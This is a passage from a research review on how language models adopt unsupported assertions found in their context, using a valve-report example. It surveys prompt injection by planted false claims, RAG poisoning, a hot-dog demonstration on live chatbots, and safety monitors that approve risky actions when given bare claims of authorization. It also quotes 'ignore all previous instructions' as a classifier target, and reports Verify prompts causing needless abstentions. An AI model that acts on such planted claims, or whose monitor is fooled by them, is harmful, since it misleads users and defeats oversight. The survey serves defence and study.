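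Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model also gains nothing by estimating how reliable a lone note is. It should follow the note whether the writer is right 60% or 95% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points, it should abstain at 60% and answer at 95%. Comparing sources improves the score under either system, because it helps the model choose the better of two conflicting notes. This would explain why Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models preferred an encyclopedia to 4chan but relied on 4chan when they had nothing else.

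Kalai and colleagues point out that searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains from guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer. They also explain why a model might not know the answer itself. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The valve's history doesn't appear in the training text at all, so a model without a note can only guess or abstain.

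The argument's weak point is the link between scores and training. The paper contains a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment comparing how often the same model abstains when trained under two scoring systems. The argument also requires an answer key in which one of the tests is the correct answer. If the correct answer is "the report does not specify", a model that follows the note scores zero. Benchmarks with unanswerable questions have such keys, and training on enough of them would reverse the incentive.

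An experimenter could state a 3-point penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and include a note from a mechanic who is right 60% of the time. A model that chooses answers to maximise its expected score should abstain. If the model still followed the note, it might have learned to do so from earlier tests, but it would not be calculating the expected score each time it answered.

### Copying words from the prompt

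Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total. From the final total, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

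Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contains "valve 17" and later "valve", an induction head raises the logit of "17". In 2024, Jin and colleagues identified context heads, which help a model use the prompt, and memory heads, which help it recall what it learned in training. When they switched off heads of one kind, models relied more on the other source. On this view, a model that answers from the valve note would be using its context heads, while its memory heads would have nothing to contribute.

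*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model becomes more likely to produce any word that appears in the prompt, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Unlike an induction head, this effect, called contextual entrainment, doesn't require the text before the word to appear again.

Researchers asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions, each preceded by a related fact, an unrelated fact, a false statement or a single random word. All four kinds of added text made the models more likely to produce words from it. The probability of such a word was typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without the added text, and it could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the meaning of the text matters too.

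To find the heads responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and searched for a small set that reduced entrainment when switched off. For questions about capital cities, the set contained 36 heads. In one example, the prompt stated that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most probable next words. With the 36 heads off, the two words fell to 53rd and 68th. The model still answered most other questions about as well as before.

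The heads involved varied by subject and made up between 3% and 11% of the total. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a fixed division into memory heads and context heads.

Liu and Chu extended the analysis to whole sentences. For a sentence c of n tokens and a question q, they measure

entrainment = (1/n) × [log P(c | c, q) − log P(c | q)].

This is the average rise in each token's log probability when the sentence has appeared before the question. It averaged 2.02 across the six models in their table. If these are natural logarithms, each token became about 7.5 times as probable, and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as probable. Even then, the sentence can be an unlikely reply, because its starting probability may be very small.

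Instruction tuning barely changed the effect. The average rose from 2.11 to 2.14 for Llama and fell from 2.42 to 2.32 for Gemma. Switching off selected heads, 2% to 4% of the total, reduced the average for all six models from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off as many random heads left it at 2.01. Switching off the selected heads also raised accuracy after an irrelevant true statement from 60.7% to 64.5%. But Liu and Chu didn't repeat this accuracy test with a false answer in the prompt, so it isn't clear that the same heads make a model adopt that answer.

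The effect doesn't always weaken as models get larger. Liu and Chu found that it mostly does, but that it strengthens slightly for false statements about the subject of the question. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) tested two older model families and found that, with size, the effect of false statements weakened while the effect of irrelevant statements and random words grew.

Entrainment alone can't explain adoption, because the label "Example:" made GPT-5.5 adopt far fewer assertions even though the asserted answer was still in the prompt. The added words in Niu and colleagues' experiment also rarely displaced the correct answer. For capital cities, it remained the most probable next word on average.

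A small boost could matter more when the document leaves the question open, because the boost doesn't have to overcome a strong preference for another answer. But if the valve report mentions both tests, entrainment raises the probability of both names, and the note adds only one more mention. An experimenter could replace the note with "The pressure test uses a blue gauge", which mentions the same test without asserting that it failed. If the model still named the pressure test as often as before, entrainment would be enough to explain its answer.

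### A weak and late push towards abstaining

Copying can explain where a model gets an answer, but not why it doesn't abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included ones with no definite answer, ones whose passage lacks the answer, and ones that need several documents when one is missing. They calculated

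margin = highest logit for a token that starts an answer − highest logit for a token that starts an abstention.

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. A random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time on average. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

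Because each head and MLP adds to the running total, the researchers could calculate how far each one pushed the margin up or down. They then adjusted all of them together to find those with the most influence on the choice, which made up about 5% of the heads and MLPs in a typical model. Those that pushed towards answering were mostly in earlier layers than those that pushed towards abstaining. When the model abstained, the running total turned sharply towards abstention only after about 80% of the layers.

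The later push towards abstaining was also weaker than the push towards answering. When the parts that favoured abstaining were moderately amplified, the models answered about a third fewer unanswerable questions. Even multiplying those parts' output by 1,000 didn't eliminate such answers, whereas a tenfold increase in the output of the parts that favoured answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

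"Late" here means in the later layers a model runs before producing its first word. Linzmayer and Elhadad also found a late effect in their resampled traces, but over many sentences of reasoning, so the two results may not have the same cause.

None of Nguyen and colleagues' questions had an unsupported answer added to the prompt. Repeating their analysis on the valve file, with and without the note, would help explain how a model comes to adopt such an answer. The note might strengthen the push towards answering and leave the push towards abstaining unchanged. The model would then still detect that information was missing, but the note would outweigh that signal. Alternatively, the push towards abstaining might disappear, which would suggest that the model treats the note as having settled the question.

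### When somebody marks the claim as false

In May 2026, researchers described an effect they call Negation Neglect. They wrote documents around invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and added warnings at the start and end of each document that the story was false. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a large Qwen3.5 model on the documents.

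Before training on the documents with warnings, the model's answers reflected belief in the claims 2.5% of the time. After training, the figure was 88.6%, nearly as high as the 92.4% after training on the same documents without the warnings. When the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead, the figure was 15.3%.

The prompt result is further evidence that copying doesn't fully explain the behavior. The documents repeated the false claims, but the model mostly rejected those claims. It could use the warnings when they were in the prompt, even though it learned little from them in training. Repetition may still have a smaller effect, given the rise from 2.5% to 15.3%.

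The training result fits the idea that models trained to predict text learn a claim more readily than the comments around it. But wording made a large difference. When the negation was part of the sentence itself, as in Sheeran "did not win", the model mostly learned it correctly. Models don't generally treat novels as fact, so ordinary training must also teach them to separate many claims from reality. Fine-tuning on many documents about one invented event is unusual and may exaggerate the effect.

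Models can heed a warning, but an unsigned note in the valve file usually carries none. If somebody had written "unverified" above the note, a model reading the file would be more likely to treat it correctly. The same label might do little if the plant later fine-tuned a model on its maintenance records. In the Negation Neglect experiments, a smaller Qwen model trained on documents that described claims as fictional or very unlikely still treated those claims as true in more than 97% of its answers.

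## How can planted assertions mislead a deployed system?

So far, the note in the valve file has come from a mechanic who might be wrong. The model could read the same sentence in a note from somebody who wants the plant to blame the wrong test, or from a program that shortened an earlier note and dropped the words "not yet confirmed".

### A false statement contains no command to detect

Security researchers have studied indirect prompt injection more than planted assertions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that a model will later read. The usual target is an agent, a model that can take actions such as buying tickets or sending emails. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that the attacker can lie instead of giving an instruction. In one of his examples, a ticket seller's page tells agents to ignore cheaper competitors. In another,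 the page promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The second page contains no instruction, and its offer is good if the seller is honest.

Developers defend against hidden commands by training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or by running a classifier to detect them. Neither defence helps with the refund offer, and a better classifier wouldn't either. An honest offer and a fraudulent one can have identical wording, so the system needs information from outside the text to distinguish them.

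*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested the classifier Prompt Guard 2 on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair made an ordinary request, and the other claimed an authorization that the user had never given. The classifier scored 0.59 at separating them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither email contained the kind of phrase that such classifiers learn to detect, like "ignore all previous instructions".

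A planted claim may even work better than an injected instruction. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) cites an experiment by Caville and colleagues in which declarative claims outperformed instructions when the retrieved sources stayed the same.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, as research agents in 60 invented cases. In each case, the model received a misleading document and decided whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, at 61.7%. Schlichtkrull gives no comparison with honest documents, so a high rate could come from a model that includes nearly everything, even if it is mildly suspicious of every source. Including a document is also weaker than endorsing it, because the summary can still tell the user who makes the claim.

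### Why open questions are the easiest target

If an inspector's report says that a test failed but not which one, a planted note can say it was the pressure test without contradicting the report. A system that compares retrieved passages will find no disagreement, because only the note answers the question. If the report had listed the leak test as failed, the two passages would conflict.

An attacker can also choose a question that nobody else has written about. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship as proof. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, but Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to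 Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so one page can easily dominate. The demonstration was harmless and involved a single claim, but it used live systems.

Bayes' rule shows why such a page deserves little weight. The mechanic's note favoured the pressure test by 4 to 1 because he would probably have written something else if the leak test had failed. Somebody who plants a note writes "pressure test" either way. If a fraction *a* of such notes are planted and the rest are right 80% of the time, the note multiplies the odds by

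[0.8(1 − a) + a] / [0.2(1 − a) + a].

For a reader who starts from even odds, the probability of the pressure test is 80% if no notes are planted, 75% if a tenth are, and 60% if half are. In a maintenance file that only staff can edit, *a* may be close to zero. It could be much higher for a web page that answers a question nobody else discusses, since whoever wrote it may want readers to believe a particular answer. The lack of other sources, which makes the claim hard to contradict, can also be a reason to doubt it.

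Some questions are open only temporarily, such as whether a new charity is legitimate. Donations usually peak right after a disaster, before reliable information about new charities is available. Fake charities were the most successful frauds in Schlichtkrull's test, where models relayed 99.5% of them, compared with 71.4% of the financial frauds. Timing can't explain that gap, because the models had no outside evidence in either case.

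### False documents in a retrieval collection

In RAG poisoning, an attacker adds a false document to a collection that a RAG system searches. The attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the document and the model adopts its answer. Published attacks include BadRAG (2024), TrojanRAG (2024) and PoisonedRAG, which *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) dates to the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) summarises this work as showing that a single planted passage can steer a model's answer.

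*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes how the attacks have changed. Some attackers optimise the wording so that the search ranks a document highly, which can leave odd strings of text that a filter can find. In newer attacks, a language model writes fluent, plausible documents without those strings.

Poisoning benchmarks typically use questions with known answers. *RAGStress* (2026), for example, replaces the correct answer in a document with a plausible wrong one, keeps the authoritative tone, and measures the drop in accuracy. That measure would miss a poisoned document about the valve, where the attack makes the model answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

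### Errors that nobody planted

Medical records had this problem before language models read them. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite studies from 2017 on diagnostic errors copied from note to note. Suppose a doctor writes "possible penicillin allergy, according to his mother" on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague copies it as "penicillin allergy", and Friday's discharge note lists a "known penicillin allergy". If a RAG system retrieves only Friday's note, the model can't tell that the allergy was first recorded as a possibility reported by the patient's mother.

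Splitting a document can have the same effect, even if nobody changes its wording. RAG systems usually divide long documents into passages and retrieve only the ones that match the question. A maintenance plan might explain on its first page that all its figures are projections, then state on page nine that new seals reduce failures by 40%. If the search retrieves only page nine, the model will report a projection as a result. It has read the passage correctly, but the retrieval step left out the page that identifies the figure as a projection.

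Several models working in sequence can lose a qualifier in the same way, and they can also add details. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes and passed each through five steps. At each step, a model wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it had no way to verify the claim. When the same model did all five steps, 62.7% of the final summaries still matched the original claim. With five different models, only 31.3% did, and on average 59% of the content in a final summary was unsupported and had been added along the way.

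The second result may depend more on the particular models than on the number of steps. The share of matching summaries fell from 79% to 42% at the fourth step alone, where Mistral took over. Cao and Dou always used the models in the same order, so they can't separate the two explanations.

A made-up figure can also become the basis of a later calculation. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), one agent reports a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, and the next agent uses it to calculate an 8.3% annual increase. The first agent confabulated the figure, while the second relied on an assertion in its prompt. Checking just the final report reduced the share of surviving errors only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the intermediate steps had removed the information that a checker would need.

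### Acting on a claim of approval

An assertion can do more damage when an agent acts on it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested models as safety monitors, which approve or refuse actions that another model proposes. The 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, would each have been legitimate with verified authorization. Hu varied only what the accompanying note stated about authorization. The table shows how often five of the 11 monitors approved the risky actions.

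| Monitor | No claim of authorization | Claim marked "unverified" | Claim with no mark | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All five monitors treated a bare claim of authorization almost exactly like a verified one. Hu emphasises how much approvals rose when a claim was bare rather than labelled "unverified", which was 89 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Much of that rise reflects how strongly the word "unverified" discouraged approval. Compared with no claim, a bare claim raised approvals by only 22 points for Qwen, but by 59 for DeepSeek. The monitors had to approve or refuse, so they couldn't ask for proof.

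Routine summarising can remove the mark without an attacker. With the mark in place, three monitors had approved at most 5% of the risky actions, but they had also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests, so the mark hadn't made them good judges. Hu then had one small model summarise the marked note and another shorten the summary for storage, and the monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. With a more careful summariser, wording about verification survived 98% of the time, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. In one shortened note, the caveat survived only as a separate remark after a flat statement that the action was authorized.

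When Hu examined the steps separately, summarisers completely dropped a claim's unverified status in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. Even if each handoff lost the status just 13% of the time, independently of the others, it would survive five handoffs only about half the time.

Kwon found a similar problem in mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that store facts from conversations. One of them took a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion and stored it as an unqualified statement that Alice had administrator clearance. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but lost that status in a session the agent never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then granted every request that exceeded her actual clearance. Those requests made up 11 of the 16 with mem0 and 12 of the 16 with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the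 same session, the model wrongly granted none.

Attributing the flat claim to a user made a difference for only one of Kwon's five models, and a forged official source had no more effect than no source. This seems to conflict with the medical tests, where models gave much less weight to claims from patients. But the bare claim already led Kwon's agents to grant every request an administrator could make, so an official source could not increase the effect. Hu's and Kwon's results come from constructed tests, and neither study documents a loss at a company using such agents.

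### What tests of live systems have found

Most evidence from systems in public use comes from journalists and fact-checkers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, chatbots' refusal rates had dropped to zero, and the chatbots repeated false claims at rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot.

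NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more detailed test with fairly reassuring results. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although Google's still debunked most of the stories.

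Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Their rarity matters for estimating how often an ordinary user meets a false claim, but it is less reassuring about planted claims, because an attacker can deliberately choose a rare question.

These audits used claims that fact-checkers had already refuted, so contrary evidence existed. A working paper by Morgan Wack, cited by NPR, comes closer to open questions. It found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing a correction doesn't always fix the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after publishing articles about the claims.

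Outdated pages can mislead a system without anyone intending it. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes a ten-week Full Fact test in which five chatbots mostly answered correctly. But several gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. The old figure may have come from a retrieved page or from the models' training, and the test doesn't show which.

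People have also begun to plant bait for automated buyers. Schlichtkrull cites a 2025 report of fake eBay listings for scarce graphics cards, with text that warned human readers not to buy. The bots these listings targeted may not have used language models.

### What determines the harm

A false claim does less damage if the system can check it. Three of Kwon's agents made no wrong decisions when they could consult a directory of clearances, though Kwon had guaranteed that the directory was right. But being able to check isn't always enough. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading material leads research agents to false conclusions, even though agents with search tools can identify misleading claims when asked to verify them. In the valve example, somebody may have to find the test log or repeat the test.

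Harm also depends on what happens after the system accepts the claim. An engineer who reads "the pressure test failed" may phone the mechanic before acting, whereas an agent might order parts or return the valve to service. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* found that the number of people who see a false claim does not reliably predict its effects. A fake video of a British MP changing parties drew relatively few viewers but came up at Prime Minister's Questions. An agent with permission to act can cause harm even if no person ever sees the claim.

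A person can prevent some of this harm if they see where the claim came from. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI mention that it had found no official confirmation. A reader who got that far would have known to check the magazine. But if a program had passed on only the first paragraph, the next reader would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable magazine, without that caveat.

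## What reduces the error, and what does it cost?

The most direct remedy is to add the missing caveat to the document before a model reads it. Other remedies instead change the prompt, the steps around the model, or the model itself.

### Marking what a document leaves out

Clarity Gate is an open-source tool that checks documents before they enter a RAG collection. It looks for claims that appear more settled than they are, such as a projection written as a result, and either marks them or sends them to a person for review. In the valve report, it might add "(failed test not specified)" after the inspector's vague phrase.

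Its developer tested the idea in December 2025 on one invented scientific document about marine bioluminescence, which contained 39 deliberate ambiguities, contradictions and undefined terms. Because the content was fictional, any model that filled a gap was making something up. Six models answered the same eight questions about a raw version of the document and an annotated one.

One passage stated that a verification phase required meeting one of "three success criteria", but the document never listed them. The next sentence gave four things that verification "may include", such as replication and statistical analysis, and Gemini 3 Flash presented the first three as the criteria. When given the annotated version, which included a note that the criteria were not listed, Gemini said so.

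Gemini 3 Flash scored 75% on the raw version and GPT-5 Mini scored 81%. Both scored 100% with the annotations. The other four models, Gemini 3 Pro and three from Anthropic, scored 100% on both versions.

On the item about the criteria, the two weaker models also answered correctly when the developer left the document unannotated and simply asked them to abstain when uncertain. The developer concedes that this simpler solution seems to be enough for this benchmark, but points out that users forget such instructions and that other people often control the prompt, whereas an annotation stays with the document.

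The developer doesn't claim that the annotations caused the improvement. The annotated document was longer, the two versions ran in separate sessions, and nobody has repeated the test on real documents. With only eight questions, a 25-point difference is two answers. The annotation about the criteria also nearly states the correct reply. The document didn't contain a false list of criteria, so the test doesn't show whether a marker would still work in a document with a note like the one in the valve file.

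*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that marking a record as unchecked reduces the error. Claude Opus 5 had to name the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain. When no text in the prompt named a code for the item, it abstained in all 36 trials. When a tool returned a record with a wrong code, it adopted that code in 14 of 24 trials. Bronder then wrapped the record in extra fields, one of which marked it "unchecked", and Claude still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, Claude gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials with the wrapper, compared with 11 of 12 without it.

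This was a small exploratory run. The wrapper added ten fields and rearranged the record, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the difference. Adoption of plain records also fell to 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated that condition four days later. In addition, a model can reasonably accept a record as the source of an assigned code. Still, the model could abstain, and adding a bare claim often led it to answer instead, as assertion anchoring predicts.

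The kind of gap may affect how well a marker works. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested models that check another model's answers against a tool's output. It kept the false answer the same and changed only the wording of the output. When misleading wording hid the output's limited scope, incompleteness or uncertainty, the checking models accepted the false answer in all 90 trials. With clear wording, they accepted it in none. Clear wording about provenance helped much less, lowering acceptance only from 18 of 30 trials to 14. That is discouraging for the valve file, where the user needs to know that the claim comes from an unsigned note.

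Marking documents also takes work. Clarity Gate can check whether a claim carries a qualifier but not whether a new claim is true, so a person has to review what it flags. With less work, a developer could put every note under a label such as "Example:", which made GPT-5.5 ignore most assertions, but the model would then ignore correct notes as well as wrong ones.

### Do instructions improve judgment?

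Asking a model to abstain when uncertain takes almost no effort. If the model then abstains more often on documents that leave the question open, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may be abstaining more often on all documents.

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to a different decision, whether to refuse a request as unsafe. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

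d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe. For documents, H would be the share of open documents on which a model abstains, and F would be the share of conclusive documents on which it abstains.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under many system prompts. Some prompts named a priority vaguely, some stated explicit conditions, and some added a fallback for doubtful cases, such as refusing by default when unsure. The average c fell from 0.506 with the vaguest prompts to 0.363 with those that had a fallback, so models refused more readily. The average d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

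A model with the average scores for vague prompts would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the average scores for fallback prompts, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%. That may be a good trade-off, but it comes from a greater tendency to refuse, with no reliable improvement in telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

The prompts most like an abstention instruction told models to answer only when the evidence supports it. Average d′ was slightly lower with these prompts than with prompts that encouraged direct answers (2.25 against 2.46). This comparison needs care because the direction of such differences varied between models, and the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The pattern also may not hold for documents, because recognising a dangerous request is a different skill from noticing that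 a report leaves a question open.

### Asking a model to check the passage

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested instructions on written passages. Each question is about a news event and has one passage that supports the right answer and another that asserts a wrong one. The most relevant questions are about events after the models' training data ends. Without a passage, the models answered at most 10% of these correctly, so their training gave them little information that could contradict a false claim.

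The baseline prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. The "Verify" prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, to abstain if it wasn't, and otherwise to use it as the primary basis for the answer. The table shows the results for the later events.

| Model | Adopted the false answer: baseline | Adopted the false answer: Verify | Correct with a true passage: baseline | Correct with a true passage: Verify |
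|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

In every model, Verify prevented more correct answers than false ones, if true and false passages are equally common. Claude mostly stopped adopting false answers by abstaining, but it also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from a true passage. Verify seems to have made Claude more cautious without improving its judgment.

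The check fails because a false passage can be relevant, consistent and sufficient. A fluent account that names the wrong winner of an election meets all three criteria. So does "The pressure test failed", which agrees with everything in the valve report.

The Verify prompt also included an instruction to give the passage priority, which did harm on its own. On the 902 most recent questions, giving the passage priority without asking for a check raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. Adding the check lowered it only to 95.6%. A developer who adds "check the document carefully and answer from it" to a prompt may therefore cause the model to adopt more assertions than it did without that instruction.

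Lai and Huang had more success with a prompt that included a warning about deliberately misleading passages and an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge first. On older events, the prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with false ones, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. On the 902 recent questions, where o4-mini had little relevant knowledge, the prompt lowered adoption only from 82.3% to 75.2% and reduced accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

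Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that a warning helped. They had three copies of a model debate questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality after some copies had read a false passage. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the copies voted on the answer, and didn't significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. These models could often work out the answer without the passage, which isn't possible with the valve.

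Telling a model to check a claim may not make it report a conflict, even when it is able to check. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, told models to verify automated findings against the medical image. With this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed false findings in 50.0% of cases, down from 83.3%, although the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' written explanations now always cited the image, but none mentioned that it conflicted with the finding.

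### Looking up the missing fact

The test log would give the model information about the valve that an instruction to be careful does not. In a second paper, *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested what happens when a model can look up a missing fact and doesn't. Each task was a table of five candidates with one entry marked as not supplied. The prompt stated that a missing entry was unknown, not false, and allowed one lookup that would reveal it. The model could name the candidate that met the conditions or reply that the answer was not established.

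Qwen3-32B named a candidate without enough evidence in 33 of 512 first replies. In one of them, the model's reasoning stated that the missing entry could change the result, but the model then treated the entry as a "no". Nobody had asserted an answer, so this error is closer to confabulation than to assertion anchoring. It also shows that an explicit marker and a rule explaining the marker don't always prevent mistakes.

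Bronder then returned to each of the 33 conversations at the point where Qwen had answered, and continued it in three ways:

1. The lookup returned evidence against the answer. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims.
2. The lookup returned a response with no information. Qwen withdrew none.
3. The lookup returned evidence for the answer. Qwen kept all 33.

The three responses differed in only one character, so the extra turn alone can't explain the corrections. Qwen changed its answer only when the new information contradicted it.

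In a separate run of 64 tasks with a missing entry, a program decided whether to look something up after the model answered. It tried every permitted value for the missing entry and worked out the correct answer for each. If those answers differed and the model had named a candidate, the program made the lookup. For the valve, it would try "pressure test" and "leak test", find that they give different answers, and request the test log.

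The rule triggered on 21 answers, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. Given the evidence, Qwen corrected all 10 and kept all 11. Accuracy rose from 54 of 64 tasks to 64 of 64, but this took 21 extra lookups and replies. A rule that triggered only on wrong answers would have needed the answer key and left the 11 lucky guesses without support.

The setup is very narrow. The table had one clearly marked gap, so the program could list every possible value. In an ordinary report, another model would first have to find the gap and work out which record could fill it. Bronder also didn't measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessary lookups in ordinary use. Gemma 4, the only other model in the study, used the lookup in all 512 first replies and never made an unsupported claim. It may have detected the gap each time, or it may look something up whenever it can.

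Other results suggest that checking helps. In a separate run of Bronder's colour-code task, Claude Opus 5 could consult a reliable source. It did so in all 144 trials and never adopted a wrong code. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), agents first committed to an answer and then received a planted one. When they had full means to check, 3 of 212 answers changed to the planted one. When their means were restricted, 66 of 209 changed, and 64 of those came from agents whose first answer was already wrong.

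A second model is a poor checker when it has no access to the facts. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, checking models gave 92 verdicts on 46 false answers. The table shows how many of those verdicts accepted a false answer.

| Question to the checking model | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

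The checking models rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked to judge whether the answer was correct. A second model asked whether the valve file supports "the pressure test" can point to the same note as the first model and agree.

### Answering selectively

When no lookup is possible, a developer can still decide which questions the system should answer. Joren and colleagues advise against always abstaining when the text is insufficient, because leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly.

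They combined two signals instead. The first, s, is 1 if a small rating model judges the text sufficient and 0 if it doesn't. The second, p, is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression then learned from past questions how much weight each signal deserved, which amounts to a score

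r = b₀ + b₁s + b₂p.

The system answers if r is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. A hospital can set the threshold high and accept fewer answers, while a brainstorming tool can set it low. Because the filter works outside the model, changing the threshold doesn't alter the answers themselves.

For a given share of questions answered, the combined score was usually at least as accurate as confidence alone. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10 points in accuracy on one set of questions when it answered only those it was most likely to get right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points on the same set when it answered about 70% of the questions. On a harder set, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the regression gave the sufficiency signal no weight and there was no gain.

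An unsupported note can make both signals misleading. With the valve report alone, s is 0 and p should be low. Adding the note can change s to 1, because a text can count as sufficient even if its answer is wrong, and the answering model may also grow more confident. The score then rises even though the system should be careful. A developer could run the rating model on the report without the note. If the report is sufficient only with the note, the system would have to name the note as its source. Joren and colleagues didn't test this, and the developer would need to know which parts of a file are unverified.

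### Training on wrong assertions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B in two ways. Standard training used questions without assertions. Mixed training used all 13 of their variants, which trained the models to give the right answer when a user or document asserted a wrong one. The table shows how often Qwen answered correctly.

| Qwen3-8B | No assertion | Correct assertions | Wrong assertions | Conflicting assertions |
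|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% | 59.9% |
| Standard training | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% | 66.5% |
| Mixed training | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% | 73.7% |

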